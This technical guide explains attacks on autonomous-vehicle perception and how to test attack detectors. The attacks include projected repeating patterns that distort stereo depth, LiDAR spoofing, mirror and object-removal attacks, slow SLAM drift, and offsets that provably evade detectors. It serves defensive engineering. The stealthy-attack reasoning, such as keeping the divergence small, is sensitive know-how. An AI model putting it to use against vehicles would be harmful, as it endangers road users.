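Here *Z* is the depth, *f* the focal length in pixels, *B* the distance between the lenses and *d* the disparity. To find *d*, the software takes a small patch of the left image, searches along the same row of the right image, and picks the most similar patch.

On a fence or a striped surface, several patches in that row look almost the same. Suppose *fB* is 100 pixel-metres and a car is 10 metres away, so the correct disparity is 10 pixels. If the software picks a copy of the stripe that is 4 pixels off, the disparity becomes 6 or 14 pixels, and the car appears to be 16.7 or 7.1 metres away. The same 4-pixel mismatch causes a much larger distance error when it makes the car appear too far away.

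Bhupathiraju, Ishizue and colleagues (2026) showed in *Illusion of Depth* that an attacker can use this weakness to control the estimated depth of a real obstacle quite finely, with only simple repeating patterns and no adversarial machine learning. They trace the weakness to how stereo cameras sample pixels and are calibrated, which can influence which match the software picks. This makes sense if the candidate matches nearly tie, because a tiny difference can then decide between them.

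On the ZED2, a commercial stereo camera, the attack made obstacles appear up to 20 metres farther away or 12 metres nearer. Bhupathiraju and colleagues also evaluated the Intel RealSense D435 camera, two widely used matching algorithms, three deep-learning models and a model that combines stereo with LiDAR. The deep-learning models had a similar weakness, so replacing the classical algorithm with a neural network doesn't remove the problem.

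In a driving test described in the University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026), researchers projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle. The perception system judged part of that vehicle to be closer than it was. A half-second attack was enough to trigger emergency braking in a popular autonomous driving framework, and the attack was feasible at up to 40 km/h in CARLA simulations.

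Half a second is ten frames at 20 frames a second. An alarm that waits for a full second of suspicious frames, to avoid false alarms, would respond only after the car had started to brake. An obstacle that seems farther away than it is could be more dangerous than an unnecessary stop, since the car may brake too late.

Bhupathiraju and colleagues report that state-of-the-art defences were ineffective. Their own defence uses similarity scores to detect and suppress the depth errors. For classical algorithms, it detects repeated patterns and prevents the software from selecting the wrong depth. The team changed the deep-learning models themselves to respond differently to such patterns.

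Sara Rampazzi, who led the research, points out that fences and other regular structures can cause the same error with no attacker present. An alarm for this error would therefore sometimes go off without any tampering, but it would still be useful because the depth would be wrong either way.

### Did the matching confidence stay high?

*Как простой узор может обмануть систему беспилотного автомобиля*, a Russian article on rusdtp.ru based on a report by Earth.com, states that the algorithm can remain highly confident in a wrong distance. But the abstract of *Illusion of Depth* gives no measurement of confidence, and the university's account doesn't mention it. The press claim is plausible, but it's third-hand and shouldn't count as an experimental result.

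Whether a repeating pattern leaves a stereo model's confidence normal also depends on how confidence is defined. Suppose a patch of unique texture has a similarity of 0.95 to its best match and 0.60 to the runner-up, while a striped patch has similarities of 0.96 and 0.95. The striped patch scores slightly higher if confidence is the similarity of the best match, but if confidence is the gap between the top two matches, it scores only 0.01, compared with 0.35 for the unique patch. This gap is the stereo version of the probability margin, and it could react strongly to a repeating pattern. The proposed defence also suggests that the similarity scores contain useful evidence, even if the final depth map doesn't.

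Deep-learning models may lose this evidence before they produce an output. PSMNet, one of the models in the study, computes a probability for each candidate disparity and outputs the probability-weighted average of the candidates. If it gave 6 and 14 pixels a probability of 0.5 each in the example above, it would output 10 pixels, which wouldn't show that there had been two candidates. An engineer with access to the probabilities might still notice the ambiguity, because their entropy would be 0.69 nats. But a network could also use the surrounding image to give one candidate nearly all the probability, and the entropy would then be low.

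*DoubleStar* (2021), an earlier attack that used light sources to create false nearby obstacles, describes stereo algorithms as matching similar features "with high confidence". This explains how matching works and refers to the first kind of confidence.

The most direct evidence comes from another attack, described in *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (2026). Researchers put a scratched glass cover over one lens of a RealSense stereo camera and left the other clean. Part of the scene then appeared in the depth map as a dense false surface much closer to the camera. Stereo cameras commonly leave holes in the depth map where they reject a match, so the dense surface suggests that the camera accepted most of the matches there. This evidence is still indirect, and scratches are not repeating patterns, but a downstream program that checked only for missing depth values would probably have found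 nothing wrong.

*DepthVanish* also used patches of repeated textures to mislead a RealSense camera in real-world conditions. Its results support the finding that such textures are a general weakness of stereo depth, but they don't establish whether confidence stays normal during the attack.

An engineer should also keep depth confidence separate from class confidence. An object detector that labels the car behind the projected checkerboard "car" with high confidence is right, even if the distance estimate is wrong. An alarm that monitors only class entropy is therefore unlikely to detect the distance error.

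### Ghost objects that resemble real ones

An attacker can inject LiDAR points that the perception model classifies as a car. Hau, Co and colleagues (2021) recount in *Object Removal Attacks on LiDAR-based 3D Object Detectors* that early equipment could inject about 10 points and later equipment about 200, still far fewer than a nearby car normally reflects. One group of researchers got around this limit by imitating cars that are far away or partly hidden. Such cars reflect few points in ordinary traffic, and the model has learned to recognise them.

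The confidence cut-off that produces the list of boxes also limits how useful box confidence is for an alarm. If the software drops boxes below 0.5, a ghost with lower confidence is a failed attack, and every ghost that reaches the planner has a confidence of at least 0.5. The confidences of these ghosts therefore overlap at least partly with those of real cars, but the amount of overlap has to be measured. Zhang, Panse and colleagues measured how often ghosts fooled their nine models, which is different from how confident the models were.

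The box's predicted variance could be more informative, because it is related to distance and to how much of a vehicle is hidden. A ghost made from the sparse points of a distant car but placed directly ahead might get a variance that is normal at 60 metres but unusual at 8 metres. An alarm with one threshold for all distances would miss this, but one that compares each box with real boxes at the same distance might catch it. Real cars that are close and partly hidden also have high variances, so the alarm would also have to account for whether anything is blocking the view. No experiment described here has tested such an alarm.

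Adding a camera doesn't always expose the false points. Duke University's *WARNING* (2022) describes an undetected attack that made nearby objects seem closer or farther away to a system with both cameras and LiDAR. The attack probably worked because a single camera image shows an object's direction much better than its distance. If the false points lie in the same direction as a real car, they match the car's box in the camera image even though their distance is wrong. The Duke researchers suggested that cars may need optical 3D sensing, or data from nearby cars, for full protection. Stereo cameras are one form of optical 3D sensing, but *Illusion of Depth* shows that attackers can mislead them too.

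### Removed objects leave no box to score

Hau and colleagues also studied the opposite attack. Many LiDARs record only the strongest return in each direction. An attacker can therefore replace a real return from a pedestrian with a stronger false one that places the point behind the pedestrian. If the attacker moves enough points this way, the object detector no longer reports a pedestrian.

They simulated this on recorded scenes from KITTI, choosing the points at random. The table shows average precision for objects of moderate difficulty, before the attack and with up to 200 moved points per object:

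| Object | PointRCNN, clean | PointRCNN, attacked | Point-GNN, clean | Point-GNN, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | 78.61 | 31.05 | 88.82 | 28.01 |
| Pedestrians | 54.88 | 19.02 | 70.34 | 26.64 |
| Cyclists | 56.33 | 9.43 | 64.44 | 3.66 |

Recall for pedestrians and cyclists fell below 25% on both models. The attack was weaker on objects close to the car, which reflect more points. All of these tests were digital. A year later, the University of Florida (2022) announced the first attack that used lasers to make a car's LiDAR itself delete data about obstacles.

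An object hidden by an attack may still leave a low-confidence box. In *Explainability-Aware Frustum Attack* (You, Xu and Demetriou, 2026), the attacker aims to lower the object detector's confidence until it misses the object. If a pedestrian's confidence falls from 0.9 to 0.3, below the cut-off, the box disappears from the planner's list, but an attack detector that reads the boxes before the cut-off could notice it. At 0.02, the box would be lost among the many background candidates in every frame. The paper measures recall and the share of objects hidden, so its results don't show how many hidden objects left a box that an attack detector could use.

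Research by You and colleagues shows that an attacker can disturb less of the scene than earlier attacks did. They calculated which narrow slices of the point cloud contributed most to the detection of a car. When they disturbed the most important slices first, recall on nearby cars fell to zero with 40% fewer slices than when they chose slices at random. The attacker in this study can see the model's confidence scores but not its weights. Disturbing fewer slices leaves less odd data that could raise a scene-level uncertainty score.

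Such a score is still the more promising signal for detecting removal attacks, because it doesn't depend on boxes. Points scattered behind a pedestrian hidden by the attack may differ from a segmentation model's training data and raise its epistemic uncertainty. The per-cell visibility map of Hallyburton and colleagues could also change, but they didn't test this. An attack that leaves a gap in the point cloud instead is harder to detect. LiDARs also get no return from the sky and from some dark surfaces, so a model trained on ordinary scans will have learned to treat gaps as normal.

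### Mirrors and genuine returns

Mirrors can add or remove objects without any false signal. Yahia, Alla and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing is Deceiving*, studied attackers who place flat mirrors near the road. The LiDAR's pulse reaches the mirror, bounces to another surface, and returns by the same route. The LiDAR assumes a straight path, so the distance it reports is

$$d_{\text{measured}} = d_{LM} + d_{MS}$$

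where *d*<sub>LM</sub> is the distance from the LiDAR to the mirror and *d*<sub>MS</sub> the distance from the mirror to the other surface. If these are 6 and 4 metres, the LiDAR reports a point 10 metres away, 4 metres behind the mirror. The timing is genuine and the pulse is the LiDAR's own, so pulse fingerprinting should accept it.

A mirror can also send pulses away from a real obstacle. The LiDAR records empty space if a pulse never comes back, and may record what looks like open road if the pulse comes back from somewhere else.

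Yahia and colleagues tested the attacks on a vehicle running Autoware. The false points corrupted its map of occupied space, caused false detections and triggered emergency braking. The researchers describe the resulting point clouds as structured and plausible, and expect a perception system to treat them as normal. The braking shows that the software acted on the false objects, but we can't tell from it whether the model's uncertainty stayed normal or rose too little to prevent the braking.

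The optics of mirrors give some reason to expect normal uncertainty. The mirror image of a stationary object stays in one place as the car moves, so successive scans place it at the same position. The points also keep the shape of a real surface, though reversed left to right. However, the LiDAR can register only the part of the image that falls within the mirror's outline, so a small mirror shows a fragment. A fragment could raise the predicted variance of a bounding box, but so would an ordinary car partly hidden behind a gatepost.

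Training data probably includes natural reflections too. Yahia and colleagues list windows, wet roads and glossy car bodies among the reflecting surfaces. If the labels mark such reflections as empty space, the model may have learned to be less confident in similar readings; otherwise, it may have learned to ignore the signs that a reading is a reflection.

### Drift in the estimated position

Localization often comes with its own uncertainty, although it produces no boxes or classes. Many robots use SLAM (simultaneous localization and mapping), which builds a map and finds the robot's position in it. LiDAR SLAM works largely by scan matching, which pairs points in the new scan with nearby points from earlier scans, discards pairs that are too far apart, and calculates the movement that best aligns the rest.

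Surroundings with plenty of structure used to protect well against spoofing, because the many real walls and corners outweighed the false points. In *D-SLAMSpoof* (Nagata, Koide and colleagues, 2026), a roadside laser injects false structures whose errors all point in a consistent direction. The attack also limits how far the false points move between scans, so that the filter for badly matched pairs of points doesn't discard them. It outperformed earlier spoofing attacks in simulations and real-world tests on four LiDAR SLAM systems, including in places with plenty of structure.

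A simplified example shows why the software may report no loss of certainty. Suppose a scan has 1,000 points, each with a random error of 5 centimetres, and an attacker replaces 400 of them. The 600 real points fit a car that has not moved sideways, and the 400 false ones fit a movement of 0.3 metres. A least-squares fit gives the weighted average, 0.12 metres. The standard error calculated from the number of points and their assumed noise is 5 centimetres divided by √1000, or 1.6 millimetres. This is the same as before the attack, although the position is now wrong by 120 millimetres.

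In this example, the typical size of the residuals, the distances left between paired points after alignment, would rise from 5 to about 16 centimetres because no single movement fits both groups. An uncertainty score that uses the residuals could therefore change when one based on the number and arrangement of the points does not.

The same distinction applies to a Kalman filter. In its standard linear form, it updates its covariance matrix, which describes the uncertainty of the estimate, with

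$$P_{\text{new}} = (I - KH)\,P_{\text{old}}$$

*I* is the identity matrix, *H* describes what the sensor measures, and *K* is the weight given to the measurement, which depends on the assumed noise. The formula doesn't include the measured position, so a true reading and a false one leave the filter with exactly the same stated uncertainty. The reading does affect the innovation, which is the difference between the measurement and the filter's prediction, and a large innovation can trigger an alarm.

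A slow enough attack could keep the innovations and residuals small too. An error that grew to 0.74 metres over a minute, roughly enough to leave a highway lane, would add about 1.2 millimetres per scan at ten scans a second, far less than the random error of a typical LiDAR point. D-SLAMSpoof, which causes persistent errors that accumulate, is not this slow. The defence developed with it compares SLAM with inertial sensors, looking for wrong directions and abrupt changes in speed. It detects D-SLAMSpoof's errors with over 90% accuracy, but the results don't show how well it would work on a slow drift.

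### A limit on every attack detector

A better uncertainty score can't always expose an attack. Khazraei, Pfister and Pajic (2022), in *Attacks on Perception-Based Control Systems*, give conditions under which an attacker can force a system into an unsafe state undetected, whatever attack detector it uses. They consider a system that controls its motion using camera images and physical sensors such as inertial units.

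The argument starts from what an attack detector can observe. Let *P* be the probability distribution of all the data it receives over time in normal operation, and *Q* the distribution under attack. For any detector,

$$\text{detection rate} - \text{false alarm rate} \;\le\; \sqrt{1 - e^{-D(Q \| P)}}$$

where *D*, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far *Q* is from *P* and is zero when they are identical. An uncertainty score calculated from the same data is subject to the same limit, as is a neural network trained on millions of attacks.

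The attacker's task is to cause a large error while keeping *D* small. A system with one variable shows how this is possible. Its true state *x*, say the angle of a balancing robot, changes according to

$$x_{t+1} = a\,x_t + u_t + w_t$$

where *u* is the control command and *w* is random noise. If *a* is greater than 1, the system is unstable, which means that it falls over unless the controller keeps correcting it. The attacker makes every sensor report *x* − *s* instead of *x*, and lets the offset *s* grow by the factor *a* at each step. Subtracting the offset from the equation gives

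$$(x-s)_{t+1} = a\,(x-s)_t + u_t + w_t$$

The reported state obeys the same equation as the real one, with the same noise. The controller keeps the reported state near zero, while the true state moves away with the offset. The only trace of the attack is the small jump when it begins.

Suppose *a* is 1.1, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, and the offset starts at 0.01. After 50 steps, the offset has grown to 1.17. But *D* comes only from the first jump and equals 0.01² / (2 × 0.1²), or 0.005. The limit is 0.07, so a detector with a false alarm rate of 1% can detect at most about 8% of these attacks, however long it runs.

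Khazraei and colleagues prove results of this kind for more general, nonlinear systems. A system is more vulnerable if it diverges faster without control and if its controller brings it back faster. A good controller helps the attacker because it quickly removes the effect of the initial jump from the reported data. If the attacker has an accurate enough estimate of the true state, the attack can be almost certain to stay hidden. Otherwise, its chances depend on how well the controller performs in normal operation.

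This attack is hard to carry out on a car because the attacker must know how the vehicle moves and falsify every relevant sensor consistently, which includes producing camera images that show the scene from the false position. An intruder inside the vehicle's network is better placed to do this than someone with a sticker or a laser. The attack would fail if *a* were below 1, because the offset would shrink. A car's sideways position is a borderline case. A small constant error in the reported heading makes the position error grow steadily, though not exponentially as it does for a falling robot.

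The limit also applies only to the data that the attacker controls or imitates. In Nagata and colleagues' attack, the laser changes the LiDAR points but can't affect the inertial sensors, so the two sets of readings conflict, and a detector that uses both can do much better than one that uses the LiDAR alone.

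## Setting the alarm threshold and testing the attack detector

An attack detector that does well on a benchmark can still be useless in a car. The car processes tens of thousands of frames an hour, almost none of them manipulated, so even a low false-alarm rate can produce many false alarms. An engineer setting the threshold should therefore start from how many false alarms the driver or the planner can tolerate.

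### From benchmark rates to hours of driving

Maag and colleagues reported their detection results at a false alarm rate of 5%. At that rate, a detector that checks every frame from a camera running at 20 frames a second, or 72,000 frames an hour, would raise 3,600 false alarms an hour.

The usual remedy, called persistence, is to raise an alarm only when several frames in a row exceed the threshold. If frames were independent, the chance that five given frames would all exceed it would be 0.05⁵, or about 3 in 10 million, and the car would have about one false alarm every 44 hours. Five frames take 0.25 seconds, in which a car at 25 m/s travels 6.25 metres.

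Requiring five flagged frames in a row before raising an alarm also lowers the detection rate. If the attack detector has a 90% chance of flagging each tampered frame, independently of the others, it flags all of the first five only 59% of the time. Requiring only four of the last five frames raises the chance of an alarm by the fifth frame to 92%, but also raises the false alarm rate to about two an hour.

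Real frames aren't independent, which matters far more than whether the rule requires four frames or five. Suppose the 5% of clean frames with high scores all come from three-second stretches of road, such as the shadow under a bridge. Each stretch has 60 consecutive frames above the threshold, so it triggers a false alarm despite the five-frame rule. The car then has 60 false alarms an hour instead of one every 44 hours, even though the rate per frame is the same. An engineer therefore has to measure false alarms per hour on continuous recordings, with the persistence rule switched on.

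### How often an alarm is real

Let *q* be the share of frames that someone has tampered with, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false alarm rate. The share of alarms that are real is

$$P(\text{attack}\mid\text{alarm}) = \frac{d\,q}{d\,q + f\,(1-q)}$$

If one frame in a million is tampered with, the detection rate *d* is 90% and the false alarm rate *f* is 5%, then a million frames produce 0.9 real alarms on average and 50,000 false ones. About one alarm in 56,000 is real. Perfect detection would improve this only to one in 50,000, while cutting the false alarm rate to 0.05% would improve it to about one in 560. For half the alarms to be real, the false alarm rate would have to be about 0.9 per million frames.

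The one-in-a-million attack rate is an assumption, but the conclusion also holds when attacks are much more common. Zhou and colleagues, who developed the batch test *USAD*, give the example of 1,000 inputs, ten of them attacked. A 5% false alarm rate produces about 50 false alarms, so false alarms outnumber true ones even if the detector finds all ten attacks.

Counting individual frames somewhat overstates the problem, because tampered frames come in groups. If each attack lasts two seconds, or 40 frames, one tampered frame in a million means one attack in about 556 hours of driving. A detector that raises a false alarm every 44 hours would then raise 12 or 13 for each attack, and one that raises a false alarm every minute would raise about 33,000.

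The base rate of attacks also varies by location. It is far higher at a junction where an attacker has set up a laser than in the rest of the city, so an alarm is more likely to be correct if several other cars have just raised one at the same spot.

### A threshold from clean scores

Conformal prediction offers a simple way to set the threshold without assuming that the scores follow any particular distribution. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) gives the rule for detecting outliers. The engineer computes the uncertainty score of *n* clean inputs that played no part in training, sorts the scores from smallest to largest, and uses as the threshold the score at position

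$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

where *α* is the target false alarm rate and the brackets mean rounding up. With 500 clean scores and a target of 1%, *k* is 495.99 rounded up, so the threshold is the 496th smallest score. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) uses the same rule to set the threshold of a safety filter.

The rule works because a new clean score is equally likely to land in any of the 501 positions among the old ones. Only five of those positions are above the 496th score, so the chance of a false alarm is 5/501, just under 1%.

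This guarantee is an average over all the sets of 500 scores that the engineer might have collected. The actual rate for one set follows a beta distribution, and in this example it lies between about 0.4% and 1.8% nine times out of ten. The tutorial recommends about 1,000 scores for most purposes, but its example has a target of 10%, and a stricter target needs more. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (2021) describes an upper confidence bound on the false alarm rate that holds for every threshold at once. An engineer can use this bound to estimate how high the rate could be with the scores actually collected.

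The number of scores also limits how strict the target can be. A 1% target needs at least 99 clean scores, and a target of one in a million needs at least 999,999. That is nearly 14 hours of video at 20 frames a second, and much longer if the engineer leaves gaps between frames to avoid near-copies.

Mistakes in the clean data can disable the alarm without anyone noticing. *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (2025) analyses why outliers in the reference data make the standard test raise too few alarms. If ten of the 500 frames came from a faulty camera and had the ten highest scores, the threshold, which is the 496th score, would come from a faulty frame. Every normal frame would then score below the threshold, and many attacks might too.

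### When the road changes

The guarantee requires the old and new scores to be exchangeable, which means they are equally likely to appear in any order. Scores from successive video frames don't meet this requirement. Five hundred frames cover only 25 seconds of one road, so their scores are a poor guide to those on the next road.

An engineer can reduce the problem by calibrating on stretches of driving instead of frames. For each ten-minute stretch, the software records the highest value that five consecutive frames all reached, and the engineer applies the rule to these values. Stretches from different drives are closer to exchangeable, and the guarantee then limits the share of stretches with a false alarm. A 1% limit needs at least 99 stretches, or 16.5 hours of recordings, and corresponds to roughly one false alarm in 17 hours of driving.

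Changes in conditions are harder to deal with. In the tutorial's example, engineers calibrate a segmentation system in the morning and use it in the afternoon, when the light is different. The tutorial shows that if the distribution of new inputs differs from that of each calibration input by a total variation distance *ε*, and all calibration inputs have equal weight, the guaranteed limit on the false alarm rate rises from *α* to about *α* + 2*ε*. A distance of 0.05 means that no event becomes more than 5 percentage points more or less likely. That is enough to weaken a 1% guarantee to about 11%, and in practice nobody knows *ε*.

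A threshold can also meet its target false alarm rate on average but far exceed it in one condition. Suppose 95% of driving is by day, with a false alarm rate of 0.2%, and 5% is at night, with a rate of 16.2%. The overall rate is 1%, but at night the alarm goes off on about one frame in six.

Weighting the calibration scores helps if the engineer knows how the conditions will change. If 1% of the calibration frames are foggy but 20% of today's driving will be, each foggy frame gets a weight of 20 and each clear one about 0.8. But 500 calibration frames would include only five foggy ones, which is too few. The formula also gives the new frame a weight, and if that frame is foggy, it carries 3.8% of the total weight. Because this is more than 1%, no finite threshold can guarantee a 1% false alarm rate, so the alarm never goes off in fog. The engineer has to collect more foggy frames before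 the weighting helps.

For gradual changes, the tutorial suggests giving recent scores more weight, for example by using only the latest *K* scores. In a car, this assumes that the recent frames had not been manipulated. An attacker who slowly raised the uncertainty could also raise the threshold, so updating it offline from checked recordings would be safer.

### Uncertainty without an attacker

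Grewal, Tonella and Stocco (2024), in *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification*, measured how a steering network's uncertainty behaves in bad weather. They trained the network on sunny drives in a simulator and then ran it at night and in rain, fog and snow. They also ran faulty versions of the network in sunshine. No one attacked the inputs, but the car left the road often enough to give 265 failures across the tests.

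They took the highest uncertainty score from each window of driving. They then fitted a gamma distribution, a skewed curve with two parameters, to the scores from sunny driving and set the threshold at a high percentile of the curve. Unlike the conformal rule, this method can set a threshold above the highest observed score, but it has to assume that the curve's shape holds where there is no data.

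The table shows precision (the share of alarms that were correct) and recall (the share of failures with an alarm), averaged over windows one to three seconds before the failure:

| Method | Severe weather or darkness | Milder rain, fog or snow | Faulty network in sunshine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo dropout, 32 runs | 22% / 96% | 26% / 83% | 63% / 95% |
| Ensemble of 5 | 42% / 100% | 91% / 89% | 100% / 92% |
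| Ensemble of 50 | 100% / 100% | 91% / 90% | 98% / 93% |

The ensembles did well at warning that the car might leave the road. The five-member ensemble warned of every failure one second ahead and of 84% three seconds ahead. But every alarm would have been false if treated as a sign of an attack, because there was no attacker. Snow and darkness had pushed the ensemble's uncertainty above the threshold set in sunny conditions.

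Grewal and colleagues claim in the abstract that ensembles detected most failures "without any false alarms", which doesn't fit the five-member ensemble's precision of 42% in severe conditions. They also chose the best percentile for each method after comparing the results. They measured false alarms on sunny drives, so the study doesn't show how often the alarm would go off in fog while the car was driving safely, which is the number an engineer most needs when using uncertainty to detect attacks.

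Unfamiliar scenes, like weather, can raise the false alarm rate, even when the change is small. Zhou and colleagues tested the two parts of *USAD* on CIFAR-10.1, a newer collection of photographs of the same ten classes as CIFAR-10. At a nominal false alarm rate of 5%, the two parts flagged 7.8% and 9.8% of the harmless batches. When the researchers raised the thresholds until only 1% of these batches triggered an alarm, both parts still detected more than 99.5% of batches attacked with PGD. Allowing for harmless variation may therefore reduce detection only slightly if the attack is strong. But new photographs of the same classes are a much milder change than a snowstorm, and the attack was not designed to evade detection.

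### Combining evidence over a sequence

Counting frames above a threshold treats a score just above the threshold the same as an extreme one. Cai and Koutsoukos (2020), in *Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, keep more of the information by converting each score into a p-value, the share of clean calibration scores that are at least as high. If 20 of 2,000 calibration scores are at least as high as a new score, its p-value is 0.01.

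They then combine the p-values of *N* frames into a single number:

$$M = \int_0^1 \prod_{i=1}^{N} \epsilon\, p_i^{\,\epsilon-1}\, d\epsilon$$

Here *ε* is a setting that controls how strongly small p-values count, and the integral averages over all its values. With *ε* fixed at 0.5, each frame multiplies the total by 0.5/√*p*. A p-value of 0.01 gives a factor of 5, and a p-value of 0.5 gives about 0.7. Ten frames with p-values of 0.01 multiply to nearly 10 million, but one such frame and nine with p-values of 0.5 multiply to about 0.2. A single odd frame therefore has little effect, while a run of moderately odd frames quickly raises the total.

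The printed formula for the p-value gives zero when a new score is higher than every calibration score, and a single zero makes the product infinite. Adding one to both the count and the total avoids this.

If the p-values were independent and evenly spread, a running product of this kind would have at most a 1% chance of ever exceeding 100 on clean data. Cai and Koutsoukos note that camera frames are correlated, so a product over the whole drive would keep growing even on clean data. One version of their method therefore uses only the latest 5 to 20 frames, which limits the growth but gives up the 1% guarantee. They assume that frames within this window differ mainly by random noise.

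The method was tested on simulated emergency braking at 20 frames a second. A network trained only on light rain estimated the distance to a stopped car from the camera image. In one run with heavier rain, its error reached almost 11 metres and the approaching car crashed. The scores came from separate networks that measure how unusual an image is, but the same calculation would also work with a perception model's entropy.

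The method detected the heavy rain in all 92 of the 200 runs that had it. With a window of 20 frames and the higher of two thresholds, it raised no false alarms in the other 108 runs and took an average of 13.3 frames, or about 0.7 seconds, to react. At 25 m/s, the car travels nearly 17 metres in that time. The calculation took about 2 milliseconds per frame.

The detector raised no false alarms in 108 clean runs, but this is limited evidence that false alarms are rare. If each run lasted seven seconds, like the one the paper describes in detail, the runs total less than 13 minutes. A detector that averaged 14 false alarms an hour would still have a 5% chance of raising none in that time. The researchers also searched for thresholds that gave a short detection delay, and they describe no separate runs for testing those thresholds.

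In a second test, the attacker painted black lines on a simulated road to mislead a steering network. The method flagged all 105 attacks, of which 69 caused a crash. The other 36 alarms correctly detected tampering but did not indicate that the car would avoid a crash. The paper reports no runs without an attack for this test, so the false alarm rate is unknown.

In *Detect Adversarial Examples with Exchangeability Martingale*, Dong, Bresson and Boström (2025) apply the same kind of test to a network's internal features to detect attacked images in a sequence. In *Testing Exchangeability for Multiple Sequences of P-values*, Boström (2025) points out that running several tests at once increases the risk of false alarms. If each of six cameras has an independent 1% chance of a false alarm on a drive, the car has a 5.9% chance of at least one. The standard (Bonferroni) correction gives each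 camera a sixth of the permitted false-alarm rate, which makes each alarm less sensitive.

### Testing a batch of inputs

*USAD*, which Zhou and colleagues published in June 2026, also pools evidence. It compares the spread of the network's internal features in a batch with the spread in a clean reference set, and it measures how much each image's features change when random noise is added. It combines the two differences into one test statistic.

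The software sets the alarm threshold by shuffling images. With 100 reference images and a batch of 50, it mixes all 150, splits them at random into groups of 100 and 50, and recalculates the statistic. It repeats this many times and raises an alarm if the real split gives a higher value than 95% of the random ones. If the batch is clean, the real split is just another random split, so the false alarm rate is at most 5%.

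A false alarm rate of 5% per batch would give 72 false alarms an hour for successive batches of 50 frames at 20 frames a second, so a car needs a much stricter rate. A rate of one in 10,000 requires at least 9,999 shuffles per batch.

On CIFAR-10, *USAD* detected every batch of ten images attacked with PGD at *ε* = 4. An adaptive attack that also minimised the test statistic reduced the detection rate to 82%, but increasing the batch size to 20 raised it to 99.8%. With the feature-spread measure alone, the rate fell from 100% to 19% on batches of ten, so the noise measure accounts for much of the robustness.

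A batch that is mostly clean is much harder to detect. The table shows how often *USAD* flagged batches at *ε* = 8, with 100 reference images and a false alarm rate of 5%:

| Share of batch attacked | Batch of 50 | Batch of 200 | Batch of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65% | 89% | 96% |
| 5% | 15% | 32% | 40% |
| 2% | 5% | 9% | 11% |

If the share of attacked images is halved, the detector needs about four times as much data to reach the same detection rate. The effective amount of data is *nm*/(*n* + *m*), where *n* is the size of the reference set and *m* is the size of the batch. With 100 reference images, this is 33 for a batch of 50 and 91 for a batch of 1,000, and it can't exceed 100 for a batch of any size. An engineer who enlarges the batch should therefore enlarge the reference set too.

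Testing inputs in batches suits image classifiers on a server better than cameras on a car. Collecting fifty frames takes 2.5 seconds, during which a car at 25 m/s travels more than 60 metres. The frames also show one street, so their features should vary less than those of a varied reference set, and the test could raise a false alarm on a clean drive because of this difference. In a small test on 65 video clips of people putting on eye make-up or shooting arrows, *USAD* detected 81.5% of attacked clips with no false alarms, but it compared each clip with a clean one of the same activity. The method seems better suited to checking a car's recordings after the drive, when the software can choose reference frames from the same road and delay does no harm.

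### A test procedure

The order of the steps matters, because any choice made after looking at the attacks makes the results too good.

The engineer sets the threshold and the persistence rule using clean drives that were not used to train the perception model or the attack detector, then measures the false alarm rate on other clean drives. All frames from one drive need to stay in the same set, because otherwise the test set would contain near-copies of the calibration frames and the measured rate might not reflect the false alarm rate on a new road. If the threshold were chosen on attacked frames instead, the results would not show how much detection depends on knowing the attack in advance, as with the 89% accuracy in the segmentation tests.

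The clean drives should include rain, night, low sun, tunnels, roadworks and a dirty lens, with a separate false alarm rate for each. Without these conditions, an alarm that responds to anything unusual can look like an attack detector. The engineer should also attack some of the rainy frames. If rain has raised the threshold or already made the model uncertain, an attack may no longer stand out, and a test that attacks only sunny frames would miss this.

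The next step is to test attack types that the developers kept out of training, and these must differ in kind. Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *Learning to Verify*, show why. They trained a second network, the verifier, on images attacked with PGD, and used one minus its probability for the first network's answer as the suspicion score. They kept 15% of the training images for setting thresholds at a 5% false alarm rate, and the rate on test images was close to that, at 5.1% to 5.6%. Every attack in the table also tried to evade the verifier:

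| Images and attack | AUROC | Detection at 1% false alarms | Detection at 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, PGD (used in training) | 0.79 | 21.5% | 38.8% |
| CIFAR-10, AutoAttack refined with PGD | 0.79 | 21.5% | 39.0% |
| CIFAR-10, attack limiting total change | 0.65 | 1.4% | 2.7% |
| STL-10, attack limiting total change | 0.88 | 47.2% | 62.0% |

AutoAttack was new to the verifier, but it limits the change to each pixel, as PGD does, and its results were almost identical to PGD's. The attack that limits the total change across the image evaded the verifier almost completely on CIFAR-10, yet was easier to detect than PGD on STL-10, another set of photographs. Testing only PGD and AutoAttack would have suggested that the verifier generalises well.

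The next step is to test the detector on physical attacks, with a printed patch or a real laser in front of the sensor. Digital attacks bypass the lens, the changing distance and the camera's image processing, so a digital test can make an attack look either more harmful or easier to detect than it would be on the road. The test also needs a control, such as a harmless poster of the same size in the same place. If the poster raises as many alarms as the patch, the detector is reacting to an unfamiliar object rather than to tampering.

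The adaptive attack should target the complete alarm, including the persistence rule, with full knowledge of the threshold. When Vashagh and Razavi-Far attacked an alarm based on the top softmax probability this way on CIFAR-10, the alarm detected 0.5% of the attacked images at a 5% false alarm rate. Its AUROC was 0.03, meaning it nearly always rated attacked images less suspicious than clean ones. A test with no adaptive attack, or a weak one, can miss a total failure like this. The engineer should therefore report how often the attack fooled the perception model and check that a very large perturbation defeats the alarm, because an attack that fails even then is probably faulty.

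The results should include the detection rate at a fixed false alarm rate for each attack and condition, along with the hours of clean driving used to measure false alarms. AUROC is not a substitute, since an AUROC of 0.79 in the table corresponds to a detection rate of only 21.5% at a 1% false alarm rate. If the detector raises no alarms in *T* hours of clean driving, the 95% upper confidence bound on its false alarm rate is about 3/*T* per hour. Showing with that confidence that a car has less than one false alarm per 1,000 hours therefore takes about 3,000 hours of clean driving with no alarms.

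Along with the detection rate, evaluations should report the detection delay, measured from the first tampered frame and converted into the metres the car travels in that time. An attack detector can have a perfect detection rate even if every alarm comes too late to prevent harm.

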